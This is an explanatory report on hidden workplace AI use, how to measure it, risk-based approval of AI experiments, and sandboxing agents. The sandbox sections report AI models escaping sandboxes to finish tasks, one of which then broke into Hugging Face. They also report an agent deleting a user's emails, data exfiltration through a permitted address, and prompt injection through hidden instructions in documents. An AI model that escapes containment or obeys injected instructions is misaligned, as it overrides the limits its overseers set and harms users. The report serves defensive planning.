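| | | Firms whose employees regularly use personal AI tools for work | Over 90% |
| Global study, via Canale and Soulis | 48,000 respondents, 2025 | Employees who admit using AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% |

The results differ mostly because the surveys measured different things. Gartner's 88 percent excludes everyone whose employer provides no AI. It can't describe the whole workforce, because only half of American employees use AI at work at all, according to a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 people, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Some employers also let staff use their own accounts, so a personal tool isn't always a forbidden one. Gartner's announcement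 doesn't give the wording of the question.

NANDA's 90 percent is a share of firms, not employees. If there were ten firms with a hundred employees each, and just one person at nine of them regularly used a personal chatbot account for work, the share of firms would be 90 percent but the share of employees would be under 1 percent. The real share of employees is surely much higher, but we can't work it out from NANDA's figure. The team also collected its 153 questionnaires at industry conferences, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mit*, and attendees are probably keener on AI than most people.

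Lenovo's figure comes closest to the definition of shadow AI, but it depends on employees knowing what their IT department oversees, and many don't. The 44 percent in the global study has a similar weakness, because it includes only people who knew they had broken a policy and were willing to admit it.

Surveys by companies that sell security or monitoring products deserve less weight, because the sponsor chooses the questions and which answers to publicise, and alarming answers help sell the product. ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, surveyed 350 IT decision makers and 350 other professionals in the United States and Canada. Three in five workers were using unapproved AI tools more than they had a year earlier, according to CIO Dive, but that could mean twice a month instead of once. A third said they had entered confidential client data into unapproved tools. That finding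 is more worrying, and it is also more useful because a manager can ask her own staff the same question.

The choice of sample can matter as much as the wording. IBM found that one in five organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, but it sampled only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind, so the figure doesn't give an ordinary firm's risk. Another vendor, which sells software for discovering AI tools, estimated that security teams see about a third of the AI in their organisations. It studied its own customers, who presumably bought the software because they suspected they were missing some of the AI in use.

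### What bans and encouragement do

Samsung first barred employees from using ChatGPT at work, allowed it in early 2023, and barred it again after staff had entered sensitive data several times, according to Techzine's *Samsung re-bans use of ChatGPT*. That May, Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that employees who misused ChatGPT risked dismissal. JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly imposed bans too, and Apple restricted its employees' use.

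Three years later, Samsung Electronics gave ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex to all its employees in Korea and to everyone in its consumer devices division worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). The company had already tested outside AI services with about 2,500 employees. It also offered Gemini and Claude in the devices division so that people could choose the tool that suited their work, Herald Business reported in *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*.

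Samsung had good reason to be careful in 2023, when OpenAI was using what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models. By 2026 it could buy a version made for businesses, so the reversal doesn't prove that the ban failed. Nobody can judge how well the ban worked without knowing how many employees used chatbots on their own phones in the meantime.

Better evidence comes from Denmark, and it is mostly about employers encouraging chatbot use. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, another 21 percent allowed it and 6 percent prohibited it.

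Among workers whose employer offered no encouragement, company chatbot or training, 41 percent had still used a chatbot for work, and 7 percent did so daily. The share who had used one was 57 percent where the employer only provided a company chatbot, 69 percent where it only provided training, and 76 percent where it only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, 93 percent had used a chatbot and 28 percent used one daily. Encouragement costs almost nothing, but encouragement alone was associated with more use than a company chatbot alone.

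Humlum and Vestergaard call this comparison descriptive. They compared workers in the same occupation with similar age, gender and experience, and the pattern held after they accounted for the firm's size, age and productivity. But employers may have encouraged chatbot use because their staff already liked chatbots. Encouraged workers may also be more willing to admit using one, though this is less of a concern when a statistics office asks. The figures combine approved and unapproved chatbots, so they don't show whether encouragement leads workers to disclose use they had hidden.

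Gartner's figure suggests that some people keep using personal tools even when their company provides one. People who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as people who used only the company's tools. They may be more enthusiastic users, but an employer who takes away the personal tools could lose some of those time savings.

Bans probably stop some people from using AI tools. In an earlier survey, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) found that employer restrictions often held Danish workers back. Only 10 percent cited a fear that AI would replace them, according to a summary by Chicago Booth. The Danish surveys can't show how much use continues in secret under a ban. Klotz and colleagues advise against forbidding shadow IT completely, because this discourages innovation and lowers motivation, but they accept that a strict ban may make sense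 for critical processes and heavily regulated businesses. That seems right for AI too, provided the firm keeps measuring use after the ban begins.

### Why people hide AI use even when it is allowed

Besides punishment, people fear how using AI will make them look. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour marketplace with workers competing for contract extensions. The workers relied less on AI when a human resources evaluator could see how much they used it, because they feared it would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement. The researchers estimate that, because of this visibility, workers missed one in four chances to do better together with the AI than the AI would have done alone.

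People also hide their AI use in surveys. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Alex Kale, Yier Ling and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60 percent said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago. When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, most cited shame and worries about seeming incompetent.

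The true figure may not be 90 percent, since people can easily misjudge how much their peers use AI. A student may hear a lot about AI from a few enthusiastic friends and assume everyone uses it as much as those friends do. Still, a manager who asks people only about their own use should expect an underestimate.

### Ways to measure hidden use

Network logs are the easiest place to start, because most firms already keep them. They record which outside services the office computers connect to, so they can show, for example, that forty people use a chatbot nobody approved. But they don't cover phones on a mobile connection or AI models that run entirely on a laptop. They also may not distinguish a company account from a personal one. At a technology company that Fortune (2025) described, the security dashboard listed ChatGPT as approved while an analyst was using a personal account to work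 on confidential revenue projections. The problem is real, although this example comes from a commentary promoting its author's monitoring product.

Scanning the computers themselves can find more. Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows that checks which programs communicate with known AI services and whether those programs also run commands. The check for AI services is needed because an agent can behave exactly like an ordinary script. In tests on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, the detector found every agent in most runs and raised no false alarms about ordinary scripts that behaved the same way.

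The detector did worse with an agent that ran on and off, catching it in about one scan in three. Hourly scans would make up for much of this. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans would find the agent about 96 percent of the time. An agent that runs once for a few seconds could still escape. The detector shows the user a notice about the firm's policy rather than blocking anything, because Canale and Soulis think that blocking tools without seeing what people use drives them to less visible ones. It doesn't read what people type.

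Expense claims show who pays for AI subscriptions and often which teams value them, but they miss free tools. In the 48,000-person study, 70 percent of employees who used AI for work used free public tools, while 42 percent used tools their employer provided.

A firm can offer an amnesty, promising not to punish anyone who reports an unapproved tool by a certain date. The reports can include what a person does with the tool, which data it handles and who else depends on it. The firm should give examples of unapproved tools, since many people don't know they are breaking a rule. It should also say what will happen to the tools, because an employee who expects to lose a useful agent has little reason to mention it. Even a generous amnesty will mostly attract the people who trust the firm most, so the firm can't use it to measure how common hidden use is.

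An anonymous survey can reach the others, if they believe it is anonymous. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers with records of what the same people had done. Among Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax, 85 percent denied it. People using unapproved chatbots have less to fear than tax evaders, but some could lose their jobs. The paper also cites research showing that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. A workplace survey that asks for department, job title and age may identify nearly everyone, so it should leave out any question it doesn't need.

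### Asking with a coin

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets people admit to something without revealing it to the person asking. Suppose a firm asks 200 employees whether they have used an unapproved AI tool for work in the past month. Each person flips a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails.

Suppose 130 people, or 65 percent, answer "yes". About 100 of them will have said it because their coin landed heads. The other 30 came from the roughly 100 people who got tails and told the truth, so about 30 percent of employees use unapproved tools. In general, if *y* is the share who answer "yes" and *p* is the share who really use such tools, then

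*y* = ½ + *p*/2, so *p* = 2*y* − 1.

The coin protects each person. If 30 percent of the 200 employees are users, all 60 of them will be among the 130 who answered "yes". A manager who saw one of those answers would know only that it had a 46 percent chance of coming from a user.

This protection makes the result less precise. With a random sample of 200 people from a large workforce, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The firm would need more than four times as many people to get the same precision. The method also fails if people are unwilling to confess to something they haven't done. If one in ten of those who got heads answered "no", the share of "yes" answers would fall to 60 percent and the estimate to 20 percent.

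Bursztyn and colleagues found that randomised response performed poorly in many of the studies that could compare its estimates with the true figures, and some estimates were negative. In one set of experiments, more than 79 percent of people said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23 percent trusted the method to keep them anonymous. The elaborate procedure can also make a question seem more sensitive.

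Other indirect methods have similar problems. In a list experiment, researchers give one group a few harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many are true for them, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much cheating with AI as direct questions did. But Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that compared list experiments with individual records, and direct questions were more accurate in both.

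A small firm is probably better off with a short online questionnaire run by someone outside management. A large one could ask half its sample directly and use the coin method with the other half. If the coin method gives a much higher estimate, the people asked directly are probably hiding something. If fewer than half the people with coins answer "yes", many of them are not following the instructions, and the firm should ignore the result.

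### Comparing what people report with what the network records

The clearest sign that a policy has led staff to hide their AI use is that reported use falls while traffic to unapproved tools does not. Suppose 40 percent of staff admit to using unapproved tools in February, the firm announces stricter rules in March, and only 15 percent admit to it by June. If as many office computers connect to unapproved AI services in June as in February, people are probably still using the tools but no longer admitting it.

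For this comparison, the firm should count computers or accounts rather than traffic volume, because one busy agent may send more data than a hundred people chatting. It should also leave out connections that ordinary software makes by itself, since many programs now have AI features that their users never open.

If reported use of outside AI tools and traffic to them both fall, the firm should check whether people have started using the approved tools more. Someone who has been saving an hour a day with a tool is unlikely to give it up because of a memo. If approved use has stayed flat, people have most likely moved to their phones, where the firm can see even less than before.

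## Deciding which experiments need central approval

Once a firm knows which AI tools its staff use, it has to decide which experiments need permission, and it makes sense to sort them by risk. Reviewers who checked every experiment would spend most of their time on trivial cases, but some review is needed to stop, for example, a clerk from connecting an untested agent to the payroll. The person proposing an experiment can do most of the sorting in a few minutes.

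### Four questions about the worst case

The user should consider who the worst plausible outcome would harm. If an agent scrambles her notes, she loses an afternoon. But if it sends a client the wrong price, the client or the firm loses money, so she has less reason to be careful.

She should then ask whether anyone could undo the harm. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Even a change to a database can be hard to reverse if it has already led to a contract or a sale.

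It also matters whether someone would notice the harm while they can still undo it. Keeping deleted mail for thirty days doesn't help if an agent deletes receipts that nobody will look for until the tax return is due.

The last question is whether an experiment becomes riskier as more people run it. A thousand agents querying the same database may overload it, even if any one of them would be harmless. Drafting memos with a chatbot doesn't have this problem, because one employee's use doesn't make anyone else's memo worse.

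If the harm would fall only on the user, or if someone would notice and undo it in time, she can go ahead. If it could fall on other people and would be permanent or go unnoticed, she should ask the centre first, unless the harm is too small to justify a review. If the risk grows with numbers, the centre should decide once for everyone, because no single user can see how many others are trying the same thing. Four invented experiments show how this works:

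| Experiment | Who bears the harm | Can anyone undo it? | Would someone notice in time? | Does it grow with numbers? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting memos that the user reads before sending | Mostly the user | Usually | Yes | Hardly | User |
| Sorting a mailbox, with no right to delete or send | User and colleagues | Yes | Usually | Hardly | User |
| Altering a customer database | Customers and the firm | Only partly | Perhaps not for weeks | Yes | Employer |
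| Publishing a way around a model's safeguards | Strangers | No | Probably not | Yes | Developer |

Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, sorted its own internal IT requests in a similar way, according to a case study that IMDA published. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, although a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent finds the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The case study shows that sorting requests this way is practical, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how safe the method is.

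Some organisations add up points instead. Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for automated decision systems. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines which of four levels a system falls into. In earlier guidance, the Secretariat described decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

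Adding up points can hide one terrible answer among good ones. The questions about impact carry at most 52 points, so a system with the worst possible impact and no points elsewhere would score 31 percent, which counts as "moderate". No real system would have such a lopsided score, but a firm should let one or two bad answers trigger a review, whatever the total.

### When a review is worth its cost

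Most emails are impossible to take back, and nobody wants a committee to approve them all. The size of the harm matters too, and a simple rule takes it into account. Let *p* be the chance that an experiment causes harm, *L* the loss if it does, *e* the share of such harms that a review would stop, and *c* the cost of the review, including delay. The review pays for itself if

*e* · *p* · *L* > *c*.

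Suppose the probability of harm, *p*, is 1 in 10,000, and a $40 review stops 80 percent of harms. An employee wants to try an assistant that drafts memos, and the worst plausible memo would cost the firm $5,000. The expected loss is $0.50, and a review would reduce it by only $0.40, so the review isn't worth its $40 cost.

Her colleague wants to try an agent that can alter the customer database, which could cost the firm $20 million at worst. The expected loss is now $2,000. A review would reduce that by $1,600 for the same $40, so the firm should require one. With these values of *p*, *e* and *c*, a review saves more than it costs when the possible loss exceeds $500,000.

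Delay can easily be the largest part of *c*. If an agent would save an employee $8,000 a year, a month's wait costs about $670 on top of the reviewer's $40. Review is then worthwhile only if the possible loss reaches nearly $9 million. A firm that answers within a day can therefore justify reviewing many more experiments than one whose committee meets monthly.

### How small risks add up

An experiment that looks safe by itself may be dangerous when many people try it. Suppose 500,000 people each run an agent with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

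1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^500,000 ≈ 39%.

If each disaster would cost $10 million, the expected loss per agent is only $10. Reviewing one agent would cost $40 and prevent $8 of that loss, so nobody would review any of them. But the agents' combined expected loss is $5 million. Reviewing them one at a time would cost $20 million. If they share a design, a single thorough review of it could cost $200,000 and prevent 80 percent of the combined loss, or $4 million. The centre should therefore decide about the whole group.

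Agents built on the same model may not fail independently. If a fault in the model makes them all fail on the same day, the chance of any disaster may be much lower than 39 percent, but thousands of disasters could happen together. The average number of disasters stays the same, but a firm or insurer that could survive one may not survive thousands at once.

A small trial will probably miss risks of this kind. A thousand test runs have only a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a one-in-a-million failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict such failures before release. They gave a model the same request many times and measured how often it produced a harmful answer. Even requests that the model usually refused sometimes had a small chance of success. If request *i* has a chance *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one harmful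 answer across all requests is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

Much of the danger often comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to produce a harmful response. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities of harm rise in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows, so they fit a line to the ten highest in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

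A developer can use this method, but it assumes that people will make the same kinds of requests after release as they did in the test. Users who experiment are the most likely to make different kinds.

### When the most optimistic person decides

In the examples so far, harm was a matter of bad luck. Harm can also happen because someone misjudges a decision that many people could have made. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can do something that affects everyone. One example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits, and one person doing so was enough to start a plague.

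Suppose ten researchers have each found a way to make a model give instructions for a dangerous chemical. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each researcher has an independent 10 percent chance of thinking otherwise and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, even if all ten are careful and want only the common good. The most optimistic researcher's judgement determines whether the method is published, and a larger group is likely to include someone more optimistic.

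Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- The people who could act can share what they know and discuss it. This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, they may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may be the very thing that does the harm.
- Each person can discount her own optimism. She should ask what it would mean if everyone else had looked at the same question and decided against acting. In one version of the model, where the typical error is one unit, a person who alone has the power to act should do so if she expects any benefit at all. If four people could act, each should wait until she expects a benefit of at least one unit.
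- People can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, such as an existing institution or a majority vote. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, because only one person's error would count.

The essay *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* adds that the problem depends on people naively following their own judgement. In its example, 15 people each have a 75 percent chance of judging correctly whether a paper would do good. If they all acted on their own judgement, a harmful paper would come out 99 percent of the time. If they reasoned carefully about the others, each would publish only about 15 percent of the time when they thought the paper was good. This helps, but talking to one another helps far more. By my calculation, a harmful paper would still come out 43 percent of the time with careful reasoning alone, compared with less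 than 2 percent under a majority vote.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who ignored the majority have done a great deal of good, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. In its view, anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed the leak. They respond to such examples by noting that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some extra rashness helped.

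Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, offers a more useful way to draw the line, based on whether a later stage will catch mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials can catch the problem. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack such checks. An employee who suggests an agent to her own team is more like the drug researcher, provided somebody does check it later. Someone about to publish a way around a model's safeguards is more like Austin, who released rabbits in Australia, because no later stage will catch the mistake.

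### The case against central approval

Central reviewers also make mistakes, and one mistake can affect everyone. If 5,000 employees each choose how to instruct an agent, a bad choice may affect a few dozen of them. If central reviewers approve a faulty template, all 5,000 may use it, and the official approval may make them less careful.

Reviewers also have a reason to refuse too often, because everyone will ask who approved an agent that leaks data, but probably nobody will find out that a refused agent would have saved a thousand hours. Lindsay expected the same of military software managers and compares it with counter-intelligence, where agencies may restrict information too much because a single spy is so alarming.

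Requiring approval from several reviewers can block more good proposals. Bostrom and colleagues point out that their argument also applies in reverse, when any one person can block a good idea. If five departments must each approve a proposal, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a good one, together they will block 41 percent of good proposals. Firms should let departments advise and have one person decide, unless a department is protecting against a specific serious harm.

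A review may also prevent little harm. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which summarises research on how companies approve software changes, reports no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team was associated with fewer failed changes. It found that slow approval led teams to release bigger batches less often, which was likely to raise the risk. DORA recommends review by colleagues who understand the work, along with automated tests and monitoring. Troubled teams may attract stricter approval, so these findings don't prove that approval boards are useless, but a firm shouldn't assume that a committee will stop 80 percent of harms.

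The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed technology changes that a sample of British financial firms made in 2019, and its findings give another reason for doubt. The firms' approval boards passed more than 90 percent of the major changes reviewed, and some boards had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports the FCA's suggestion that the boards coordinated changes more than they checked them. The high approval rate could also mean that people prepared their proposals well because they knew a board would see them. Even so, the FCA found that failed changes accounted for a quarter of high-severity incidents.

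### What to do when the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows the exact chance that a new agent will damage a database. Fortunately, the rule often gives the same answer across a wide range of guesses. To see how wide, turn it around and calculate the value of *p* at which review just pays:

*p* = *c* / (*e* · *L*).

For the memo assistant, this threshold is 1 in 100. The firm should skip the review unless it believes more than one memo experiment in a hundred will cost it $5,000. For the database agent, the threshold is 1 in 400,000. The firm should insist on a review unless it is confident the risk is lower than that, and such confidence would be hard to justify for a new tool. The original guess of 1 in 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without changing either decision.

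Past records can supply a starting guess at how likely an experiment is to cause trouble. Out-Law News reported that 1.6 percent of all changes in the FCA's sample caused an incident, as did 3.8 percent of major changes. About one incident in seven affected customers, or roughly one change in 450. Changing a bank's systems differs from trying an AI agent, and most of these incidents were presumably far from the worst case. But a manager who claims that an agent with access to live systems has a one-in-a-million chance of causing any trouble should explain why it is so much safer than ordinary software.

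A firm can also test its guess about *e*. It can mix ten proposals with known faults in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch three, *e* is around 30 percent, although ten cases give only a rough estimate. At that rate, the database agent would still be worth reviewing, because the review would save $600, but the firm should also look for better reviewers.

If plausible guesses lead to different answers, changing the experiment may be easier than arguing about the numbers. The colleague could run the agent on a copy of the database, or let it read records but not alter them. Either change would greatly reduce *L*, and the trial would produce evidence about *p*.

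An approval questionnaire needs a rule for questions that applicants can't yet answer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. That could make the least understood systems look the safest. Departments must repeat the assessment before a system goes into use, which should catch some of these errors. Choosing the highest-scoring option would make early experiments look too risky, since they always involve unknowns. It is better to mark the answer as unknown, name someone to find out, and limit the experiment to harmless data until they do.

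### How to recognise a bad sorting

If nearly every experiment is classed as "high risk", the sorting has failed. Reviewers will have a long queue and will rush through the dangerous proposals as quickly as the trivial ones. For this reason, DORA warns against treating all changes equally, and it also warns against adding approvals after every failure. Users will also learn to disguise their experiments, as the military programmers did when they passed off their software as Office files.

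If users rate almost no experiments "high risk", they may be choosing convenient answers, or the questions may miss the real dangers. The ratings could also be right, since a firm whose staff only draft memos should have few dangerous experiments. A reviewer can find out by checking a random sample of the experiments that users rated safe. If five of 50 involve agents that can alter customer records, about a tenth of the "safe" experiments are probably misclassified.

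The centre should keep the same kind of record of its own decisions, including how long people waited and what they expected to gain. Otherwise, the only mistakes anyone will hear about are the approvals that went wrong. The centre can then revisit some refusals after six months to see whether other teams or firms have tried the same idea safely.

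## Building a sandbox people will use

Employees can try many risky ideas without asking permission if their mistakes can't affect anyone else. A sandbox contains those mistakes by limiting the AI tool's access to files, networks, accounts and money.

Suppose an insurer's claims team wants to try an agent that reads each new claim, looks up the policy and puts the claim in a queue for quick payment, review by an adjuster or fraud investigation. A bad version could expose medical records or treat honest customers as fraudsters if it ran on the live system. In a sandbox, the team could learn in an afternoon whether the idea is worth pursuing.

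### How a sandbox confines an agent

The technology department first decides where the agent will run. A container walls off a group of programs but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine has its own core, so a hostile program has one more barrier to break through. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker. Both protect the rest of the employee's computer, but they also cut the agent off from the programs installed there, so the claims team couldn't test whether it works with the old policy software on their desktops. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, gives a similar reason for rejecting a throwaway virtual machine for OpenAI's Codex, which has to work with a developer's real files and tools. Windows instead runs the agent's commands on the real machine with reduced rights.

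The next limits apply to files. The agent gets one folder, and the department chooses what the agent may do there. Cowork, for example, offers read-only access, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. These limits stop the claims agent from overwriting policy records or opening the payroll. But they also keep the team from discovering that another department's weather records would help it spot false storm claims, because nobody thought to put those records in the folder.

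A list of permitted network addresses keeps the agent from sending customers' records to a stranger or downloading malicious software, but it also prevents the team from trying a new website that estimates repair costs. OpenAI explains that its cloud version of Codex eases this restriction with a set-up phase, which can download the software a task needs before the agent starts work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) adds that file limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent with free network access can send out anything it can read, and one with free file access may be able to remove its own network limits.

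The list of permitted addresses needs care, because permitting an address lets the agent use every function of the service there. Anthropic learned this when an outsider showed that data could leave Cowork through an address the product needed to function.

The agent also needs a way to log in. The firm can give it a temporary credential instead of the clerk's password. This credential expires at the end of the session, and the firm can cancel it without locking the clerk out of her own account. Better still, a program outside the sandbox can hold the real password and attach it to approved requests, so that the agent never has it. An attacker who takes over the agent then gets little they can use later. But short-lived credentials disrupt long experiments, such as an agent that checks every day for three weeks whether a claimant has sent the missing documents.

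A spending cap limits the damage from an agent that gets stuck in a loop. If sorting a claim costs 20 cents, a cap of $200 allows a test on 1,000 claims, and an agent that keeps rereading the same claim will cost at most $200. But the team would have to ask for a higher cap to test a whole month's claims or a more expensive model. The cap belongs in the billing account because an instruction to the agent to spend carefully could get lost, as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent did.

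Logs help people discover harm and work out its cause, though they don't stop it directly. OpenAI (2026) records what its staff ask Codex to do, what the agent does and which connections the network rules block. Its security team uses these records to tell an attack from an honest mistake. Logging reduces privacy, and people who feel watched may experiment less. Isolation can also keep a firm's existing security software from working fully, as Anthropic's business customers found when theirs could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

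Finally, the sandbox can save a copy of the files before each change and restore it if something goes wrong. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a prototype that recovered from all 20 failures he induced. Installing software took 6.5 seconds with the prototype instead of 4.7, mostly because it copied the whole 250-megabyte workspace. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a faster design that saves only what has changed. This design can return to an earlier state within a few milliseconds, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

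The claims team can't rely on undo in two cases. First, Yan's prototype restores the files only when a command reports an error, and otherwise discards its copy of them. An agent can put 400 claims in the wrong queue without causing an error, so the insurer should keep the copy until someone has checked the results. Second, restoring files can't undo a sent email. The sandbox should deliver outgoing mail to a dummy mailbox, although this means the team can't learn how real claimants would respond.

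Any of these limits may fail. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and Prasakis mentions an OpenAI system that escaped one and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also found that widely used isolation software was reliable, while a component it had written itself failed. A firm should use established software where it can, and choose its test data assuming it might leak.

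### What each kind of test data can reveal

The claims team can use invented claims, masked ones (real claims without names and other identifying details), full copies of old claims, or the live system:

| Data | What it can reveal about the claims agent | What it can't reveal | Harm if the sandbox fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Whether it follows the rules, stays within its limits and resists planted tricks | How it handles the mess of real claims | Almost none |
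| Masked | Whether it copes with real spelling, missing pages and odd requests | Errors that depend on the details removed | Some, as people may still be identifiable |
| Copied | How its sorting compares with past decisions, including for different groups of customers | How staff and claimants react to it | As bad as a leak of the original |
| Live | How it performs on today's claims, with real people responding | Rare failures, unless the trial is large | Real losses for customers |

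Invented data is better for testing the limits than for measuring accuracy. The team can write a claim letter with hidden instructions telling the agent to approve it, and see what happens. For this reason, Anthropic recommends trying unvetted outside tools on fake data first. But if the agent sorts 98 of 100 invented claims correctly, this may only show that it shares the writer's idea of what a claim looks like.

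Masking has to be consistent, with each address getting the same replacement every time. If the insurer picks a new random address for each claim, two claims from the same house no longer match, and the agent can't spot a customer who claims twice for one burst pipe. The insurer still can't use masked claims to check whether the agent sends people with certain surnames to the fraud queue more often. The free text may also identify a customer, for example by describing the theft of the town mayor's boat.

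Full copies let the team compare the agent's choices with what adjusters decided. But a closed file contains the adjuster's later notes, where the agent may find the answer, so the team has to cut each file back to what it contained on the day the claim arrived. Some old decisions were also wrong. If an honest claimant gave up after a refusal, the file will make the refusal look correct.

The team can start using live data with a silent run, in which the agent sorts today's claims but nobody acts on the results. This shows whether the agent can handle claims from a sudden storm or a new type of policy. People have to use the results before the team can see whether adjusters stop checking the claims that the agent marks as simple, or whether claimants learn which words bring quick payment.

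The team should use the least sensitive data that can answer its question. For example, testing whether the agent can read handwriting requires real handwriting but not anyone's name.

### Why people leave the sandbox off

A sandbox can make work quicker. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, the agent asked for permission 84 percent less often because it could act freely within fixed limits. This is Anthropic's own figure and measures interruptions rather than accidents, but fewer interruptions are a benefit users notice. Isolation can also slow work down. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that one design, which separates an agent's third-party components from one another, added less than 30 percent to the running time of most requests.

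Even so, many people don't use sandboxes. Of the 68 coding agent users Prasakis surveyed, only 26 ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried. He recruited them through his professional network, his university and a start-up community, and a third worked in security, so office workers in general may well use sandboxes less.

Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. They wanted something "nearly invisible", and some wanted to save a working set-up as a template. Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the protection wasn't worth the effort.

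That suggests turning the sandbox on by default, but not all developers do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex had the most serious protection, Claude Code's was optional and Mistral Vibe had none. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) also found no common standard. Zed, a code editor, now stops agents from writing outside the project or using the network unless the user changes the rules.

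For the claims team, the technology department could prepare a sandbox that opens with one click and contains 2,000 masked claims, a mock version of the claims system and the usual office tools. Each added convenience may carry some risk. Prasakis's own sandbox, SideKernel, automatically shares the user's working folder, which is convenient but lets the agent destroy anything in it. In his comparison, SideKernel and a product from Docker each had 19 of the 23 features he looked for, and three rivals had 12. Because he chose the features and built SideKernel, the comparison is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

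Someone should also check that the sandbox is really on. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's built-in sandbox may silently fail to apply when it runs inside a container. An easy test is to tell the agent to write to a forbidden folder and contact a forbidden address, then confirm that both attempts fail.

### OpenClaw and the agents people run themselves

In early 2026, many people skipped all of this and used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released it in November 2025. It is free, runs on the user's own computer, connects to whichever AI model the user chooses and takes orders through apps such as WhatsApp. It can book a table or check in for a flight. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), security experts worried because the agent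 can see private data, communicate with the outside world and read material from strangers. Any stranger's message could therefore contain instructions to send the private data somewhere. The claims agent would have all three abilities too, unless its sandbox removed at least one.

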